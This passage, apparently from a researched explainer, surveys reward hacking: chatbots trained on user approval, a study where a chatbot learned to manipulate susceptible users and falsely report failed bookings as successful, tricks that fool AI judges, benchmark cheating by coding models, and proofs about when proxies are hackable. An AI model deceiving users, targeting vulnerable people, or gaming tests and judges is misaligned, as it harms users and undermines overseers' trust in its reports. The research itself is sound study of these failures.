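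This happened because people often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. A reward model fitted to those reactions correctly predicts that farewells in ordinary conversations go with hearts, but that prediction is a bad guide for an agent that can choose when to say goodbye. People gave the hearts because the conversation was good, and saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation good.

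The goodbyes can't account for most of the 28% increase. The researchers think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The increase was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of messages receiving a heart to 0.128%. By this measure, users did like the new version more, although its helpfulness score fell. Another bias led the reward model to give low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

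A small verbal habit can also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more often after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures.

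The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI then trained later models on some of the answers that mentioned goblins, which reinforced the habit. It later removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit. The reward scored a style and did not come from users' votes, so the case isn't evidence of what users like. It does show that training can reward a trait nobody chose and that the trait can persist after the reward is removed.

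### Singling out the users who can be swayed

Heart and thumb ratings reward a chatbot for whatever pleases users on average. A chatbot that knows something about each user can earn more approval by treating people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), because letting a model manipulate real people would have been unethical.

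The researchers trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in four kinds of conversation. Another language model played a user who wanted support with a problem such as addiction or anger, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice, or an opinion on politics. It also rated each of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. After each round, the algorithm made the chatbot more likely to answer as it had in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to answer as it had in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

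When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds, despite its safety training. It encouraged users to return to drugs, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks of choices they were considering. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error, so the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

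The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that most users rewarded good advice and only some rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The chatbot could read a short profile describing each user as easily persuaded or independent. Even when only 2% of users were easily persuaded, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else good advice. In one example, it received nearly identical messages from a restaurant owner who had lost his temper. It helped him explore the causes of his anger when his profile said he was independent, but told him to shout at his staff more when it said he was easily persuaded.

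The chatbot learned to identify vulnerable users without being programmed to, because flattering only them earned the most reward. Flattering everyone would have lost reward with 98% of users, and flattering no one would have lost it with the other 2%. The chatbot could also learn from clues unrelated to gullibility. When susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by color preference.

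The chatbot made more mistakes when the clues were weaker. In two versions with no profile, it had to rely mainly on how users replied, because their opening messages were subtly different in one version and identical in the other. Half of the users were susceptible, and the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% with the others. Williams and colleagues suspect that these rates depend on the mix of users. If flattery gains as much reward with susceptible users as it loses with the others, it raises the expected reward whenever the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 50%. A slight hint is enough to pass that level when half of users are susceptible, but the hint has to be very strong when only 2% are.

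The researchers tried two safeguards during training. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a stronger model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about its success and began talking people out of booking, which the filter had more trouble recognising as harmful. For example, one user had mentioned worrying about subtitles at a film festival. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

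Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, because those tests didn't contain the profiles that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harm, so the scores would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

These results show that training can produce this behaviour, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. Real chatbots do seem to tailor their agreement to the user, at least slightly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Including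 a conversation with a different person also raised it, so tailoring doesn't explain all of the increase.

### When is approval worth learning from?

User feedback also contains information about quality. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and paid raters working from written guidelines may not know what users need. Han and colleagues found that users often gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

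That correlation supports using predicted approval to compare models, but it is weaker evidence for training models on predicted approval, because none of the ten versions had learned to exploit the reward model. Continued use is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people may come back to a chatbot that flatters them.

Recent user studies show that approval and accuracy can diverge widely. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. In a survey about language research, the model sided with the user's stated view on 71.7% of questions when given no special instructions and 54.8% when told to be objective. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the model's accuracy was 59.6% by default, 81.9% with the objective instructions and 8.7% with strongly sycophantic ones.

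About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The strongly sycophantic version did not get significantly higher ratings than the default, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. The objective instructions may have made the model sound colder as well as more willing to challenge people, so its lower ratings could partly reflect its manner rather than its accuracy. A developer training on these ratings could not separate the two.

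Approval is most useful when users can judge what they are rating at the time. They know whether an answer was clear, dealt with their question and had a welcome tone. They are much less able to judge whether a medical claim is true or a plan will work, so a high rating in those cases may show only that the answer matched what they already believed or wanted.

Waiting before asking for a rating helps with some of these cases. Someone who arrives at a restaurant and finds no reservation will stop approving, which supports OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction. But someone whose false belief the chatbot confirmed may never learn that it was false, and can stay satisfied for years.

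## Why do designers fail to foresee how a reward will be exploited?

Designers can read every term of a reward formula they write, yet the behaviour it rewards still regularly surprises them. The best-known case is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game that most people understand to be about finishing a race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

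The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The boat's circle is a positive reward cycle, like the dog's lap through the garden. Nobody expected it because people who think about a boat race picture boats going around the course, some faster than others. Among those boats, the better racers may well hit more targets, so the score looks right for every behaviour they imagine.

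### A few imagined behaviours against thousands of attempts

Designers check a reward by imagining or watching some behaviours and asking whether the better ones score higher. The agent tries far more behaviours during training, which favours those that score highest. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of small coding models, which produced more than 19.3 million attempts, or about 59,000 per run.

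A behaviour can therefore be too rare for a designer to notice but common enough to turn up in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, collected 174,760 answers to maths problems from a small language model. Only 19 contained any of 14 known tricks for fooling an AI judge, such as answering with a single curly bracket. Someone who read 100 of these answers would have had about a 1% chance of seeing a trick. At the same rate, a training run of 76,800 answers would contain about eight such answers. That was too few for any trick to spread in the researchers' short runs, but longer training gives a rare trick more chances to earn a reward.

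Designers also imagine details that the formula leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. A designer thinking about stacking pictures the block the right way up, in which case a high bottom face does mean that something is underneath. A fuller description would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the two blocks to line up.

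### What nobody thinks to write down

Some requirements seem too obvious to state, such as that a car should stay parked if driving is certain to end in a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training agents to drive and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten rewards, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

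They then asked how much risk each reward would accept. A reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when

return of staying parked = p × return of a successful drive + (1 − p) × return of a crash

where p is the probability of success. Suppose that a successful drive of 10 kilometres is worth 100, staying parked is worth 0, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway is worth −50. Then p is one third, so the reward favours driving until two drives in three end in a crash. To rule out driving that causes more than one crash per million kilometres, the crash would have to be worth about −10 million. A designer who chose −50 because it sounded severe would be wrong by a factor of 200,000.

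Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. With a heavier penalty for crashing, however, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

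Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained an agent, watched it, and adjusted the formula until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the published work, and think this may be because the designers had noticed and closed them during this process. But trial and error reveals only the faults that the current agent exposes. Knox and colleagues offered eight checks, most of which don't depend on watching an agent, including the comparison of a crash with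 staying parked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that some of these checks, such as checking whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour, are impractical by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and it found no automatic alternative.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts write rewards for a much simpler task. The 30 participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent to live on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

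Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide it.

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Only hungry | Only thirsty | Neither | Best policy for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
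| The goal itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Eat, and fetch water when thirsty |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Correct if food and water are close, otherwise stay hungry |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Keep drinking forever |

A rough calculation shows why Participant 23's sensible-looking rewards fail. Eating earns 1 per step, 0.5 more than waiting by the water. The agent becomes thirsty after ten steps on average, so a visit to the food gains about 5. It must then walk back hungry and thirsty, earning 0.55 less per step than it would by waiting. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is three to nine steps from the water, so the walk back reduces the gain by 1.65 to 4.95. At nine steps, this cancels nearly all the gain, and the agent also becomes thirsty before reaching the food 61% of the time, so it does better by never leaving the water.

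Of all participants, 83% wrote a reward that was correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% wrote one that was also correct when they were in opposite corners. For the other 53%, the best policy under their reward was not the one they wanted. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so some participants may have tested their rewards only on easy layouts.

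Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The experts made the same mistake as online workers who train cartoon dogs, even though they knew how the algorithms worked.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the study offered a bonus for the best combination of reward and algorithm, which gave participants a reason to tailor one to the other.

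In a separate experiment without participants, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A reward that works well with one agent may therefore work badly with another. All of these results come from a single small task, but its simplicity makes the experts' errors more striking.

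### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about the intended reward rather than as its definition, since the written reward may fail in situations the designer didn't consider. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so it doesn't occur to her to mention lava, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it.

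The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that worked well on her own maps:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(β × intended return of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the designer's maps)

The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward. Alice's maps had no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, and the robot has to treat the two rewards as equally likely.

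The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose each square of lava might be worth 10, 0 or −10 points, the direct route crosses two of them, and a detour loses 4 points. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that plans for the average drives through it. If the robot plans for the worst case instead, it takes the detour, because it would lose only 4 points rather than a possible 20.

On simulated maps, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also avoided a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors that had always agreed on Alice's maps gave conflicting readings about a new kind of square. The literal robot might rely on the one sensor that Alice's reward mentioned, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward relied on a program that labelled every square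 as dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned using the program's labels rather than the raw sensor readings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest having it ask the designer instead. The method also requires a reward that worked where the designer tested it. In Booth and colleagues' study, five of the 30 experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts. The boat race would be worse, because the lagoon was part of the course the designers had chosen. An algorithm could infer from the behaviour their reward produced there that they wanted the boat to go in circles.

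A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), proposes a method in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. The robot then infers a single intended reward from all of them, so the designer doesn't have to find one formula that works in every environment.

### When a larger agent finds a different solution

Even a reward that has passed every test can fail when a designer trains a more capable agent on it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured each agent's score on both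 the flawed reward and the intended one.

With five of the nine rewards, larger agents scored lower on the intended reward, and in four of those five the score dropped suddenly at a particular agent size. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a side road. The intended reward was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, but larger agents stopped their cars on the side road and never merged.

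A made-up example shows why stopping can earn more reward than merging. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and one is waiting to join them. If it merges and everyone slows to 23, the average speed is 23. If it stops for good, the average is 20 × 25 / 21, or about 23.8. The proxy reward, average speed, is therefore higher when the waiting car never arrives.

When the researchers also let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its intended reward fell. Comparing the two rewards on ordinary behaviour wouldn't have given much warning either, because they were positively correlated in most cases, even where larger agents exploited the difference.

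The size of the problem depends partly on what the researchers counted as intended. In the epidemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents ignored the political backlash against restrictions when no illness is visible, but some governments might have welcomed the policy. One Riverraid reward, for surviving without shooting, turned out to be harmless. Larger agents generally survived longer and scored more points, although some exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

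Pan and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on extrapolating the trend in smaller agents, because it may not show that the true reward is about to drop.

### Have newer models shown the same thresholds?

Some recent experiments with language models have found that reward hacking can appear abruptly during training or as model size increases. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a model-size threshold for hacking on a coding task, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of only 0.08. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which hacking began after a particular training step, which varied widely between runs. The proxy reward then kept rising while a cleaner measure fell or stalled. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began as the true reward levelled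 off in two models and as it dropped in two others.

Comparisons of finished models, however, often find less reward hacking in stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests and measured reward hacking as the gap between their scores on the visible tests and on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gaps were never zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, which each completed more than 85% of the tasks. The highest exploit rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

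These results don't refute Pan and colleagues, who studied a different question by training every agent on the flawed reward and changing one ability at a time. The finished models came from different companies, which may have trained them specifically not to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about scale from these results.

A stronger model can also solve more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models and found that most hacked more as tasks became harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking generally fell as models solved more problems, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks. If so, a designer who tests a new model on last year's tasks could see it cheat less, even though it would cheat just as often on the work it is meant to do.

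### Are failures predictable in kind?

Reward hacking may be more predictable than these surprises suggest. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the lagoon, but a careful designer might have expected the agent to find some loop. The best evidence is that collected cases fall into a few groups. Krakovna and colleagues, who had gathered about 60 cases by April 2020, trace such failures to causes that include badly designed guiding rewards, incomplete descriptions of the goal, errors in human feedback, and bugs in simulators. For example, one simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

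*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) sorts surprising results from a neighbouring field into similar groups. Researchers in digital evolution score a population of programs or simulated creatures, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat. The paper's organisers asked these researchers for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. In one group, the score didn't measure what the researcher wanted. In another, evolution exploited bugs the researchers didn't know about. The other two groups are mostly happy surprises, where evolution did better than anyone expected or arrived at a solution also found in nature.

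Collections like these can't show how often designers foresee a problem. A designer who spots a loophole in advance closes it and has no failure to report, and both collections select for unusual behaviour. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened. Classifying past failures is easier than predicting which kind will come next.

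The boat race suggests that knowing about a kind of failure isn't enough to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to a guiding reward that doesn't sum to zero around a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell had published the rule for avoiding that mistake 17 years earlier. Knowing the kind of failure helps most when designers carry out a check for it, such as comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked. It helps less with mistaken assumptions about the world. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, those are often details that never occurred to the designer, so they wouldn't be on a checklist.

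### Forecasting exploits before training

Two recent studies made predictions before training and then tested them. Lyu and colleagues studied small models that solve maths problems and receive their reward from an AI judge, which compares each answer with a reference solution. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The researchers therefore calculated each trick's exposure:

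exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step, a figure called its exposure. In the main experiment, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

The model rarely used these tricks on its own, too rarely for the study, so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained them. Reward hacking then took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the trick with the highest exposure spread first. Predicting the first trick by how often it fooled the judge would have been right in only six of those runs, and predicting it by how often the model used it would have been right in two. The researchers later blocked one trick in each of four runs, and their recorded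 predictions were right in three.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. Models exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a less accurate judge (0.933) in only one.

The forecasts covered only the first trick to spread. In some runs, another trick later replaced it and fooled the judge more often. The researchers also chose among 14 tricks they already knew about, so the method can't predict a new one.

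Deng and colleagues forecast when hacking takes over, which they define as the first training step where at least half of the attempts are hacks. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks how likely a model is to solve each problem correctly, hack it or do something else. It learns from real training runs how each batch of attempts changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to make predictions for eight new training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model.

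The typical error in the predicted timing was 11.3%. Running each plan five times and using those results as the forecast gave an error of 23.5%, because the timing varied so much from run to run. How often a model hacked before training wasn't enough to predict the timing, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also made hacking worse.

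SimHack needs earlier runs in which a program can already recognise the hacks, and its experiments used two known loopholes in coding tasks. A developer could use it to choose a safer training plan when a loophole is known but hard to remove. To use it on CoastRunners, someone would first have had to discover the lagoon loophole.

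## Can a proxy reward ever be proved safe to optimise?

Forecasts of reward hacking cover only loopholes that someone has already found. A proof could cover every behaviour an agent might learn, including those nobody has imagined. Skalse and colleagues worked out what such a proof would require. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

proxy return of B > proxy return of A, but intended return of B < intended return of A

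If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the intended return, whatever path training takes.

Suppose a designer tests a cleaning robot's proxy reward on the first three behaviours in this table, and the robot discovers the fourth during training.

| Behaviour | Intended return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the hall | 2 | 1 |
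| Clean the hall and the study | 4 | 2 |
| Tip dirt out and sweep it up again | −1 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the first three behaviours correctly, so it is unhackable relative to them. With the fourth included, the behaviour with the highest proxy return has the lowest intended return. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on both the two rewards and the policies the agent could adopt.

### What can a proxy leave out?

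Skalse and colleagues consider a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot earns 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If it either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. To earn more, it must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for any loss from neglecting the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

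The safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. Its average proxy return is 0.9 and its average intended return is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning the attic every day and never the kitchen, the proxy return rises to 1 and the intended return falls to 1.

Many learning algorithms use stochastic policies, which choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable in only two uninteresting cases: either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies identically.

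### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

The proof is simplest for a robot that can flip a weighted coin at the start of the day to choose between two behaviours, then stick with the result. Its average return is the weighted average of the two behaviours' returns. Suppose cleaning the hall is really worth 3 rather than 2, and the dirt-tipping trick is unavailable. The proxy still ranks the other three behaviours correctly, but it may misrank a mixture of them.

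| Policy | Intended return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the hall every day | 3 | 1 |
| Clean both rooms on 62.5% of days, otherwise do nothing | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Switching to the mixture raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return because cleaning the hall is three quarters of the way from worst to best on the intended scale, but only halfway on the proxy scale. Whenever a policy's positions on the two scales differ, some mixture falls between them, and switching from the policy to that mixture moves the two returns in opposite directions. An unhackable proxy must therefore put every policy at the same position as the intended reward does, and so rank them all the same way.

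Many agents choose using only the current state, so they can't remember a coin flip. For these, Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is then a simple sum:

return = the sum, over all states and actions, of reward × visit count

Since this sum is linear, each reward has one direction in which changing the visit counts increases the return fastest, or no direction if every policy earns the same. Unless the two rewards have the same direction or one of them has none, some small change in the policy will increase one return and reduce the other.

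The argument needs only a small region of policies in which the agent can vary its behaviour in every way. The theorem therefore still holds if the designer considers only policies with close to the best possible return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

A finite list of policies is different, because the agent can't make arbitrarily small changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every reward can be paired with another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They gradually rotate the reward's direction until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. A tie doesn't count as hacking.

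This result covers all non-random policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. But it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and checking a particular one directly would require comparing the intended returns of all the policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for only two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the repaired proxy. This helps a designer who wants to replace the first with the second, but it doesn't cover the policies the agent passes through during training.

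### When the proxy omits something people value

Hackability means some harmful change is possible. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising a proxy is certain to end badly. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The intended reward is the sum of four attributes that people value: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limits on users' attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. In the table, the starting values are made up, and no attribute can fall below zero.

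| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation helps, because revenue and engagement are low and easy to improve. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further to improve one the proxy includes.

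The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Their main theorem says that the outcome can be as bad as you like, but this conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- Improving one attribute indefinitely requires giving up another.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do great harm.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute matters less and less compared with what it costs.
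- The agent keeps optimising the same proxy without limit.

The last assumption matters because optimising an incomplete proxy can help people for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how much people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the proxy includes the most sensitive ones. At the midpoint, all four have a sensitivity of 0.1, and after that the two attributes the proxy omits are more sensitive. They prove that small steps are beneficial if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the agent doesn't waste resources.

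A proxy can increase with everything people value and still be unsafe to optimise because it makes the wrong trade-offs. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a restaurant's agent that is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both are highest when the agent spends the whole budget on cheap meals and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

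More generally, they consider outcomes in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They prove that each such outcome maximises some proxy of this kind. The possible harm is therefore limited by the worst of these outcomes, which may be much better than the worst outcome overall.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models a less extreme case, in which an agent divides its effort among several kinds of quality. If effort is equally productive in each, the agent most neglects the kinds that the evaluation can't measure. It also puts too much effort into anything the reward overvalues, such as length or user satisfaction.

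### Correlation under a reference policy

Since almost no proxy is unhackable, that standard can't separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a weaker standard based on a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before RLHF. A proxy qualifies if its correlation r with the intended reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower intended return than the reference policy, so a policy that improves on the reference policy by less than hoped isn't hacking.

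*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a correlated proxy can fail. A chatbot has three possible answers to a request.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | Acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between acceptability and the proxy is 0.88, because C is too rare to affect it much. But C has the highest proxy reward, so unlimited optimisation makes the chatbot always give the least acceptable answer.

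Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm a given change of policy can do:

gain in intended return ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. Here it equals the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives, minus 1. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 1/0.49 − 1 = 1.04, and one that always gives C has a divergence of 1/0.02 − 1 = 49.

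| Policy | Proxy reward | χ² | Lowest acceptability the formula allows | Actual acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.55 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Always A | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Always C | 0.64 | 49 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The formula guarantees that always giving A is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee this for C, whose slightly higher proxy reward requires a much larger departure from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty needs to be stronger when the correlation is lower.

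The usual KL penalty rises much more slowly for unlikely behaviour. Always giving C has a KL divergence of only 3.9.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which are visit counts scaled to add up to 1. RLHF normally compares the policies' probabilities for each action. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy when compared action by action, but it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

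The researchers tested these penalties on three of the simulated tasks from Pan and colleagues' study and on a chatbot task in which a larger reward model supplied the intended reward. The table gives the median intended return from five training runs; higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
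| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

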